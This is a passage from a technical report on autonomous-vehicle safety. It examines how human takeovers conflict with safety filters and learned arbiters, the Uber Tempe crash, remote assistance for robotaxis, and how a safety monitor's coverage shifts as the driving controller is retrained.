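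Retraining can also damage a model's existing skills. Direct imitation improved Ren and colleagues' overall result but lowered success in cut-ins from 86.9% to 84.9%. Gao and colleagues got the best results when takeover data made up 20% of the training examples, and the worst when it made up 100%. A higher average therefore isn't enough to justify an update. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) require the retrained model to be validated before release.

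## When human input and hard constraints conflict

In the last two sections, a takeover always changed what the car did. If the car also has a safety filter, the filter may reject the person's action too, so developers have to decide which takes priority. There are three basic orders of precedence. F(a) is the filter's output for action a, and the other symbols are the same as before.

| Order of precedence | Executed action |
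|---|---|
| The filter checks the person's action too | F(I · a_h + (1 − I) · a_p) |
| The person can override the filter | I · a_h + (1 − I) · F(a_p) |
| An arbiter compares estimated outcomes | During a takeover, a_h or an alternative action, whichever has the higher estimated value |

### A worker waves the car across a solid line

Suppose roadworks block the car's lane on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. A worker has stopped the oncoming traffic and waves the car past. The filter forbids crossing a solid line, so the policy waits. The person supervising the car sees the wave and steers left.

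If the safety filter also checks the person's action, the car stays behind the barrier even if the worker is clearly waving it through. The same rule would protect the passengers if the person had misread a wave meant for someone else.

Deleting the solid-line rule may not be enough to let the car proceed. Suppose it needs to drive 60 m in the oncoming lane at 5 m/s, which takes 12 seconds. An oncoming vehicle at 50 km/h covers 167 m in that time, so the filter needs about 227 m of clear road to verify the manoeuvre. If a bend limits the view to 100 m, a set-based filter has to allow for a hidden oncoming vehicle. The worker has made sure that no vehicle is coming, but the filter has no input for that information.

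If the person can override the filter, the car crosses and the trip continues. But if a motorcyclist has ignored the worker's stop sign, the filter no longer protects anyone, and the person has to notice the motorcycle and brake.

A compromise is to let the person change one of the filter's assumptions instead of switching the filter off. The person could confirm that the worker is holding oncoming traffic, and the confirmation would apply only to this stretch of road for the next 20 seconds. The filter would then stop assuming that there are hidden vehicles and let the car cross the line, but it would still brake for any vehicle that the sensors detect. A motorcyclist who appears 100 m away at 50 km/h would take about seven seconds to cover that distance, and the car can stop within 2.5 m by braking at 5 m/s².

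With an arbiter, the result depends on the value estimates. Suppose crossing has a value of 8 when the worker waves the car on and −20 when the worker signals it to stop, while waiting has a value of 3. If the network's inputs don't include the signal, it can only learn the average value of crossing. If workers waved the car on in half of the training cases, that average is −6, and the arbiter always overrules a person who tries to cross. If workers waved it on in 90% of cases, the average is 5.2, and the arbiter lets a person cross even when the worker is signalling the car to stop.

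The inputs to the three published designs below would not distinguish a waving worker from one holding up a hand. Two of the designs use 240 lidar-style distances, the car's own state and its route, and the third uses the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The person intervening is the only source of information about the worker's gesture, so an arbiter that overrules that person discards it.

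### PE-RLHF: the person or a traffic model

Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, developed PE-RLHF for training with unreliable teachers. It extends HAIM-DRL, an earlier method from the same group, by adding a second source of actions during takeovers. This source combines two standard traffic models. The intelligent driver model sets the acceleration:

acceleration = α · [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s\* / s)²]

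Here α is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s\* the desired gap. In the experiments, s\* is 10 m plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds, and it is larger if the car is closing in on the vehicle in front. The other model, MOBIL, handles lane changes. It adds the car's gain in acceleration to a tenth of the change in acceleration for the drivers behind, and the car changes lane if the total exceeds 0.2 m/s².

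The policy drives until the person takes over. The software then estimates the value of the person's action a_h and the traffic model's action a_m, and applies this rule:

executed action = a_h if Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a_m) ≥ 0.5, otherwise a_m

The person can therefore stop the policy but doesn't control what replaces it. If the estimates are 6.3 for the person's action and 6.0 for the model's, the car follows the model. Each estimate is the average of several networks, which the researchers train beforehand on 10,000 steps of human driving.

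In the blocked-lane example, the traffic model would be a poor alternative. Huang and colleagues found that it often got stuck behind broken-down vehicles, cones and roadblocks, because it mainly describes how moving vehicles interact.

The PE-RLHF experiments in MetaDrive used two kinds of teacher. Experienced teachers had spent at least 20 hours in the simulator, and novices had spent less than one hour. The last column gives collisions divided by the average distance driven.

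| Method | Teacher | Collisions in training | Success | Collisions per test drive | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic model alone | None | – | 31% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| HACO | Experienced | 37 | 82% | 1.45 | 0.83 |
| HACO | Novice | 166 | 75% | 1.88 | 1.26 |
| PE-RLHF | Experienced | 17 | 85% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| PE-RLHF | Novice | 35 | 83% | 0.77 | 0.44 |

The arbiter helped novice teachers most, cutting their training collisions by 79%, compared with 55% for experienced teachers. In a separate comparison, PE-RLHF without the traffic model had 39 collisions in training and 1.48 per test drive, about the same as HACO. The researchers ran their sensitivity tests only once, but the effects were in the same direction as in the main results.

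The arbiter used the experienced teachers' actions in roughly 60–70% of takeovers. For novices, the share started at a similar level but fell almost to zero by step 25,000. By then, the novices still decided when to interrupt the policy but had almost no influence on what the car did next. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to a decline in the novices' driving, perhaps from fatigue. They may be right, but the share depends on the arbiter's own value estimates, so it isn't independent evidence that the novices drove worse.

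### Is it really no worse than the traffic model?

The paper claims that the learned policy performs at least as well as the traffic model, even when the human teaching is poor. The policy taught by novices had more collisions per test drive than the traffic model (0.77 against 0.49). Its collisions per metre were about the same, because it drove 176 m on average, while the traffic model often got stuck and drove only 109 m. The novice-taught policy also earned a much higher average reward (376 against 206).

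The theoretical claim depends on how accurate the value estimates are. Suppose the arbiter departs from the traffic model only when the estimated gain is at least ε, and the estimated gain is never wrong by more than e. The true gain is then at least ε − e, and the expected return J satisfies:

J(arbiter) ≥ J(traffic model) − max(0, e − ε) / (1 − γ)

If e stays below the threshold of 0.5, the arbiter can't do worse. If e is 0.7 and γ is 0.99, as in the experiments, the loss can reach (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.99) = 20, equal to the reward for reaching the destination.

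The e in this formula is the largest error, not the average one. Takeovers tend to happen in unusual situations, where the networks had few training examples and their errors are probably largest. Averaging the outputs of several networks removes some random error, but they were all trained on the same data, so they share its gaps. The published proof avoids this problem by assuming that the arbiter has the true values.

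The inequality also requires that Q measure what happens if the traffic model drives after this action. PE-RLHF's published training formula instead calculates Q as if the expert who supplied the data keeps driving. In the blocked-lane example, pulling out may get a high Q value because an expert would complete the pass. If the arbiter then switches to the traffic model halfway, the car may stop in the oncoming lane.

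The proof also assumes that the arbiter compares actions at every step, but PE-RLHF compares them only during takeovers. If the person overlooks a danger, the policy's action goes ahead unchecked. The proof doesn't cover the tests, where the policy drives alone.

Even a valid guarantee would apply to reward, not safety. The reward in these experiments is based on progress, speed and arrival, while collisions are counted separately. A policy can therefore receive a higher reward than the traffic model and still have more collisions.

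### C-HAC: a learned copy of the person

In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a person takes part only in the first stage of training. C-HAC, the method it presents, first learns a human-guided policy from takeovers in the same way as H-DSAC, described earlier. It then makes a copy of this policy that continues to learn by trial and error from a hand-written reward. At each step, an arbiter chooses between the human-guided policy, which stays fixed, and the copy.

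A network predicts a mean return Q and a standard deviation σ for each policy's action. With r for the self-learning policy and g for the human-guided one, the arbiter calculates its confidence that the self-learning policy's action is better:

P = Φ((Q_r − Q_g) / √(σ_r² + σ_g²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The self-learning policy drives only if P exceeds 1 − δ, which is 0.85 in the experiments. Suppose its action has a predicted return of 12 and the human-guided policy's action has a predicted return of 10. If both predictions have a standard deviation of 1.5, P is 0.83 and the human-guided policy drives. If both have a standard deviation of 1, P is 0.92 and the self-learning policy drives.

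This rule is more cautious than comparing averages, but σ measures how much returns vary, not how unfamiliar the situation is. A network that was never trained on roadworks may still predict a small σ. The human-guided policy can't help either if the teacher never demonstrated how to respond to a waving worker.

In MetaDrive, the second stage added 950,000 training steps. It raised the success rate from H-DSAC's 83% to 91% and cut collisions per test drive from 0.31 to 0.16. Training in this stage caused about 140 collisions, compared with 7,440 when the underlying algorithm trained alone for a million steps. But no person was there to prevent those 140, so developers could hardly run this stage on public roads.

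Performance also dropped during the second stage before it improved. The drop was 20% with the full rule, 50% when the arbiter compared only the averages, and 70% when the self-learning policy drove without an arbiter. The arbiter made the transition smoother, but performance still fell below the human-guided level.

The paper nevertheless gives a lower bound on the return of the combined policy:

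J(combined) ≥ J(human-guided) − (1 − β) · √2 · σ_max · Φ⁻¹(δ) / (1 − γ)

Here β is the weighted share of steps on which the human-guided policy drives, and σ_max is an upper limit on σ. With δ = 0.15, Φ⁻¹(δ) is −1.04, so the minus signs cancel and the formula implies an improvement. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the implied gain is 73 if σ_max is 1 and 147 if σ_max is 2. This can't be right, because assuming a higher upper limit on σ can't make the car drive better.

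The proof appears to contain an error. It needs a lower bound on the difference between the two policies' values but uses an upper bound, taken from the states where the human-guided policy drives. A valid version would again depend on accurate values. It would also need to estimate those values assuming the human-guided policy drives afterwards, whereas C-HAC's network learns values for the self-learning policy in the second stage.

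The road test can't show whether the arbiter made the vehicle safer, because Li, Wang and colleagues don't compare driving with and without it. The test appears to be the campus test described earlier for H-DSAC.

### Merging with a personal risk preference

People can also influence a driving policy before the trip. In Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, the user chooses a risk level from 0 to 100%. Software combines this level with the traffic density to set the cost limit d, between 0 and 0.1, for Lagrangian training.

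| Risk preference | Dense traffic | Medium traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Small limit | Small limit | Medium limit |
| Neutral | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
| Aggressive | Medium limit | Large limit | Large limit |

The software uses fuzzy logic to blend neighbouring categories. For example, it sets the limit at 0.0595 when the risk level is 45% and the density is 0.57 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. The policy's inputs don't include the preference, so changing the preference apparently requires another trained policy.

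A shield then checks every action without receiving the user's preference. A user who prefers aggressive driving can get a policy that tries to merge sooner, but can't make the shield accept a smaller gap. This separation avoids a conflict during the drive because the user's input affects only the soft constraint. It works for differences in taste, but not for the blocked lane, where the person knows something about that moment that no general preference could express.

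The shield predicts the car's path under the proposed action, looks five steps ahead, and applies three rules:

- If a merge to the left would bring the car too close to another vehicle, it slows down instead.
- If the car has already merged and the policy proposes moving back to the right, it holds its speed and lane instead.
- If speeding up or holding speed would leave the car alongside a vehicle in the target lane, it slows down instead.

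The second rule is for efficiency rather than safety. If a worker waved the car back to the right after it had merged, the shield would block the move even if the lane was empty. A hard constraint that includes the designer's idea of sensible driving will conflict with human input more often than one that only prevents collisions.

The shield also doesn't guarantee safety. When it checks a merge, it assumes that other vehicles keep their speed, a weakness it shares with the 2019 lane-change filter. It never checks whether slowing down is safe for the traffic behind. The paper's proof that the shield improves safety assumes that each replacement action is safer than the original, which is what the proof needs to show.

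In simulated dense traffic, the full method merged successfully in 99.0% of attempts and collided in 0.3%. Its underlying algorithm, without the constraint or the shield, succeeded in 94.5% and collided in 1.0%. PPO did as well as the full method in dense traffic, with 99.5% success and the same collision rate. In medium traffic, the full method collided less often than PPO (0.5% against 1.8%). These results support using a constraint and a shield together, but they don't separate the effects of the two.

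### What the policy learns from an altered correction

An arbiter or filter that changes a person's action may also change what the policy learns. During a takeover, PE-RLHF raises the value of the executed action and lowers the value of the policy's proposal. If the arbiter chose the traffic model's action over the person's, the traffic model's action is the one whose value rises. The training record contains the policy's proposal and the executed action, but not what the person wanted to do.

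In the blocked-lane example, suppose the policy brakes gently with (0, −0.2), where the first number is steering and the second is acceleration. The person steers left and accelerates with (0.3, 0.2), but the arbiter executes the traffic model's (0, −0.3). PE-RLHF uses the same angle-based takeover cost as HACO. The policy's proposal would cost 1.55 when compared with the person's action, a strong sign that something was wrong, but it costs zero when compared with the executed action because both brake with the wheels straight. The value update also has little effect, because it raises the value of one braking action and lowers the value of another that is almost identical. The policy therefore learns almost nothing from the intervention, even though the person intervened because it was stuck.

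The merging method also stores only the executed action, so the policy gets no negative feedback when it selects an unsafe merge and the shield brakes instead.

Storing the person's original action instead can also train the policy to behave wrongly. If the policy can't perceive the worker's signal, the data contain only a barrier, a solid line and a person who steered across it. The policy may learn to cross solid lines at any roadworks, including those where nobody has stopped the oncoming traffic. The filter would block these proposals, but the policy would then depend on it to prevent a mistake that training had introduced.

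A fuller record would include the policy's proposal, the person's action, the executed action and the rule that changed the person's action. Developers could then tell which corrections the filter was right to block. In the blocked-lane example, engineers need to give the system a way to recognise the worker's signal before the policy can learn when to follow it.

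## People supervising vehicles in service

A person who is allowed to overrule the software still has to notice a problem in time. A supervisor in the driver's seat may be looking at something else. A remote supervisor sees the scene through cameras, with a delay, and may be busy with another car.

### How long a takeover takes

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated car travelling at 70 mph (31 m/s). Nothing dangerous was happening, so participants could choose when to take over after the request. The median time was about 4.5 seconds when they had only been monitoring the car and about 6 seconds, or almost 190 m of travel, when they had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

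People react faster in an emergency, but these participants also had the advantage of an alert from the car when they needed to take over. A supervisor who has to spot the software's mistake may get no alert.

### Why better automation makes supervision harder

Supervisors pay less attention when automation rarely fails, an effect known as automation complacency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US transport accident investigator NTSB, reviews studies that found this effect in air traffic control, aviation and shipping. People are less likely to detect a failure when failures are rare.

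Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used a simplified flight simulation in which participants did two tasks by hand while an automated system watched engine gauges for faults. Participants noticed only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about 80% when its reliability kept changing. People seem to learn to stop checking a system that behaves the same way for a long time.

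Improving the software also gives supervisors less practice. A supervisor who has to correct the car once an hour makes about 40 corrections in a working week. If the software becomes a hundred times better, the same person makes one correction every two and a half weeks, and looking away almost never has bad consequences. Supervisors may then miss enough errors to cancel out the improvement. If the software makes a tenth as many errors but the supervisor misses half of them instead of one in 20, the number of uncorrected errors stays the same.

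### The collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a multilane road, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) with one operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and from a camera facing the operator.

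| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down |
| 5.6 s | Radar detected her, and the system classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
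| 1.5 s | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognised an imminent collision and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengaged when the operator turned the wheel | Began steering left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

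The system detected the pedestrian early enough but could not predict her path. Every time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them.

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed the software to suppress emergency braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact speed.

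Removing the one-second wait would not have prevented the collision. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the software's limits, a rough calculation gives an impact speed of about 35 mph, because the braking would have built up too slowly. Uber later raised the jerk limit, which controls how quickly braking builds up, to 20 m/s³. With the same maximum braking, this would have lowered the impact speed to about 23 mph.

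The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched these off while its software was driving because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that the system Uber switched off could have saved her life.

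### What the operator was doing

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the pedestrian after leaving a bend 3.9 seconds before impact. That driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. Someone watching the road can reasonably be expected to react that quickly, but 1.9 seconds is much shorter than the typical takeover time of the people who had been reading in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator.

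The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. The operator had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. In the months before the crash, the few checks it made caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules.

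After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Such a camera can detect an operator watching a phone, but it can miss one who looks at the road without taking in what is happening.

### Advice from a distance

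Companies that run driverless taxis rely on remote staff. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about these workers. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) summarises the answers. All seven companies use remote assistance, and Tesla also allows remote driving.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the car? | Network delay in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
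| May Mobility | No | 0.10–0.14 s, at worst 0.5 s |
| Motional | No | 0.3 s to the assistant, 0.08 s back |
| Nuro | No | 0.2 s |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from a tool for clearing a lane at up to 2 mph | 0.15 s in the US, 0.25 s overseas |
| Zoox | No | At worst 0.333 s |

A typical request starts when a car stops because it can't decide how to continue. In its letter to Markey, Motional describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls near a pick-up point. The car stops and sends the remote assistant a proposed plan. The assistant can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if its software judges the manoeuvre safe.

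Waymo's cars contact remote staff when they need help, so nobody has to watch a screen for hours in case something goes wrong. This avoids the weakness that the Tempe crash exposed. Waymo says in Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* that its staff "are not passively monitoring" vehicles.

Remote assistance works only if the software detects that it needs help. The Tempe system did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have been too late for a remote assistant to help. Until then it classed its plan as valid, so it would not have requested assistance.

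### When the advice is wrong

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office doubts this because of a recent NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

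The companies' assurance is more convincing for some mistakes than for others. If an assistant approves a path with a person in it, the car's sensors can detect the person and the software can reject the path. But if the software asks for help because it can't tell whether a stop sign applies, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The roadworks in the previous section posed the same problem, since only the person could see the worker's signal.

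Markey's office also questioned whether the remote assistant held a US driving licence and whether a delayed image contributed, but did not establish either. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local licence. The longer connection adds a tenth of a second of delay, which matters little when the car is stationary, so the assistants' knowledge of American traffic rules is probably a greater concern.

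### What delay does to remote driving

Delay matters much more when a remote person is steering and braking. If the video is 0.3 seconds late, an operator driving a car at 10 mph sees it 1.3 m behind its true position. If a child steps out in front of the car, the operator sees this 0.3 seconds late and takes one second to react, and the command takes another 0.1 seconds to reach the car. The car travels 6.3 m before it begins to brake, then 2 m more if it brakes at 5 m/s². At 2 mph, the total stopping distance is only about 1.3 m.

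The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that even a 0.3-second delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

Most of the published delays also appear to cover only the network connection, although Markey had asked how long it takes from a car's request until a person starts to help. For a car blocking a junction, the time until someone answers is likely to matter far more than a few tenths of a second of network delay.

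### Tesla's collisions under remote control

In its letter of 26 March 2026, Tesla described remote driving as a last resort. TechSpot reports that operators may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. The operators are Tesla employees in Austin and Palo Alto, according to NDTV's *Tesla Admits Remote Human Operators Control Its Self-Driving Cars*.

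In May 2026, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* described two Tesla robotaxi collisions under remote control, based on newly unredacted reports to NHTSA. Both cars carried a Tesla safety monitor and no passengers. NHTSA's September data release brought the number of remote-control crashes to five, according to an analysis by the news site Electrek, reported in UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

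| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A kerb and a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | Not given |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

Delay can't easily explain all of these collisions. At 0.4 mph, a car moves only 5 cm in 0.3 seconds. The Dallas car was squeezing between a concrete mixer and the parked SUV, so the operator may have misjudged the gap. The speed limit probably kept the damage small but did not prevent the collisions.

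Tesla does not publish how often its operators take control, so the five collisions can't be turned into a rate per takeover. The rate would be one in ten if operators had taken control 50 times, and one in 1,000 if they had done so 5,000 times. The distance driven under remote control is also unknown.

Remote driving was involved in about one in seven of the 36 robotaxi incident reports, but that share doesn't show whether remote driving is more or less dangerous than the software. Even if the incident rate for remote driving were known, comparing it with the software's rate would require care, because remote operators take over where the software is already stuck, such as in narrow alleys.

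### Many cars, few helpers

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. This is enough only if most cars rarely need help and don't all need it at once.

On 20 December 2025, that second condition failed during a power cut in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

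A rough calculation shows that such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose an assistant takes 30 seconds to handle each request, so 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. If each of 600 cars reaches a dark junction after every two minutes of driving and always asks for confirmation, the assistants can't keep up. Each car gets an answer once every 4.3 minutes, so it spends about 2.3 minutes standing at each junction. The waiting cars also block other traffic, including the emergency services.

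Hiring more staff would shorten the queue, but most of the extra staff would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Waymo instead decided to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. This reduces waiting by removing some human checks, which is reasonable only if the software handles dark junctions well by itself. As in the Wuhan outage, one cause stopped many cars at once, but in San Francisco the shortage of staff was part of the problem.

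### The companies' case

The companies argue that a car which only accepts advice doesn't depend on a fast connection or a quick human response. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the trucking company compares its remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. If nobody answers, the truck must still be able to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway. Aurora also argues that an attacker can't use a remote steering function if the truck doesn't have one.

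The drawback is that a stuck car may stay where it is until someone arrives. Motional says in its letter that it may send staff to the vehicle if advice doesn't solve the problem. Tesla's remote driving could clear a blocked lane sooner. Waymo has a more limited tool for this, which lets trained staff move a car forward at a fixed steering angle. Waymo told Markey that it had never used the tool outside training, according to UA.News.

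Motional also argues that its cars are learning to manage without help. Around 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This suggests that the software got better at passing obstacles, but it doesn't show that the cars need less help overall, because the share would also fall if requests about other problems had increased. None of the seven companies told Markey how often its staff help, so outsiders can't check whether that number is falling. May Mobility replied that such figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. This is a fair objection to ranking the companies, but each company's own trend would still be useful.

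Working conditions differ widely too. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's assistants work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Both companies keep personal phones away from the work. Neither letter gives evidence on how shift length affects the quality of the advice.

### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. An industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published a voluntary best practice in 2023. It limits remote assistants to giving information and advice, and it covers their training. Aurora, which led the work, says it follows the best practice.

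California's DMV goes further by reviewing remote assistants based in the state and adding them to a company's permit, according to Nuro's letter to Markey. The draft Chinese standard mentioned earlier covers how the car responds when remote help fails, not the staff who provide that help.

On 31 March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would also introduce a bill with reporting requirements and standards for remote staff's location, qualifications and acceptable delay. If the reports covered the number of remote takeovers and the distance driven during them, regulators could calculate the collision rate that is missing for Tesla.

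## Whether two layers are safer than one

The case for a second layer is usually a multiplication. If a controller would cause one crash every 100,000 km and a safety monitor prevents 99% of these crashes, the car should crash once every 10 million km:

crash rate = rate of controller crashes × (1 − coverage)

A safety monitor is a separate component that watches for hazards and triggers an emergency response, such as full braking. Its coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that it prevents. The crash rate of the whole system is therefore the controller's crash rate multiplied by the share of crashes that the monitor misses. This formula appeals to developers because demonstrating a very low crash rate directly takes an enormous number of test miles, whereas they could measure the two factors separately with much less testing. They could also reuse the old coverage figure after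 updating the controller. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this solution "illusory" because coverage depends on the controller being monitored.

### Why coverage changes with the controller

Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of collisions with vehicles straight ahead but only 20% of collisions with people who step out from the side. The table shows crashes per million kilometres for one controller and two possible updates to it.

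| Controller | Straight ahead | From the side | Total without monitor | Coverage | Total with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 100 | 76% | 24 |
| Update A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 43% | 17 |
| Update B | 10 | 40 | 50 | 34% | 33 |

Update A removes mistakes the monitor mostly caught. Coverage drops sharply but the car becomes safer, so a drop in coverage doesn't by itself mean the car is more dangerous. Update B halves the controller's crashes but makes the car less safe, because it doubles the mistakes the monitor handles badly. A developer who reused the original coverage of 76% would expect 12 crashes from Update B, when the actual number is 33.

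Some training methods may push controllers in this direction. A policy trained with a penalty for safety interventions, as described earlier, learns to avoid the mistakes that the filter catches but not the ones it misses. Terrosi and colleagues asked whether training on a monitor's alerts would further reduce the monitor's coverage, but they did not test this. Human supervisors have a similar problem, since they are more likely to miss an error when errors become rare.

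### Five controllers and one monitor

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in the CARLA simulator. Their controller was a single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that did everything from perception to motion control. They saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The monitor was conventional code without machine learning, and it used lidar, which the controller did not. It compared two consecutive measurements to estimate how fast an obstacle was approaching, and braked when the car was about to run out of stopping distance.

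Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios, one for every combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. Each starting point had a route through 15 other places. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

To find out which crashes the monitor would have prevented, the researchers recorded the controller's actions and replayed each run exactly, letting the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If it could brake sooner, an early false alarm could slow the car so that it never met the same hazard. They counted every earlier alert as a false alarm. At its top speed of 50 km/h, the car travels 28 m in two seconds.

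C2 and C5 were the two safest controllers when they drove alone. The table gives their crashes per kilometre.

| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | Coverage, C2 | Coverage, C5 | C2 with monitor | C5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Pedestrians doubled | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Vehicles doubled | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
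| Both doubled | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

At every traffic level, C5 was safer than C2 without the monitor but less safe with it. The reversal was largest with twice as many vehicles, where C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor and 18% more often with it. Averaged over the four levels, C5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. A prediction that assumed C2's coverage would have been 0.107, which is 39% too low.

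By the reasoning above, C5 must have caused, per kilometre, more crashes of kinds that the monitor could not prevent. The paper does not break the crashes down by type, so it is unclear which kinds these were. C5 may, for example, have driven faster towards obstacles or hit more things from the side.

### How strong is this evidence?

The fall in coverage from 75% to 60% is convincing, because a drop that large would hardly ever happen by chance with up to 600 crashes per controller at each traffic level.

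The evidence that the whole car became less safe is weaker, and the paper gives no margins of error. If all 600 runs with doubled vehicles ended in a crash, about 150 of C2's crashes and 240 of C5's got past the monitor. With counts that small, a difference of 18% or more in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. C5 was 13% worse on average over all four levels, which is harder to explain by chance. But all five controllers came from one training run, and a second training run might have produced a different pattern.

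Training also reduced the average crash rate with the monitor by about a third, from 0.256 per kilometre at C1 to 0.174 at C5. The controller improved by more than half when tested without the monitor, so tests of the controller alone would overstate the car's improvement.

Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The controller was immature, and even C5 alone crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres. A controller that crashes once in a million kilometres may make quite different errors. The monitor also could not cause a crash in this test, because it braked only when a collision was already coming. The researchers present their numbers as proof that the effect exists, but say they can't tell whether it is common or rare in real vehicles.

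### Related findings since then

No replication of the experiment appears to have been published by October 2026, but other studies show further ways that adding a layer can fail to improve safety as much as expected.

*Mosaic* (2023) monitored neural network controllers for several kinds of machine and switched to a traditional controller when it predicted danger. Both safety and performance improved in five experiments. In some others, either safety or performance fell, mainly because the traditional controller was poor or the safety condition was badly chosen. In one comparison, the traditional controller scored 0.97 for safety and the two networks scored 0.51 and 0.53, so switching helped. Where the traditional controller was worse than the network, switching could not make the system safer.

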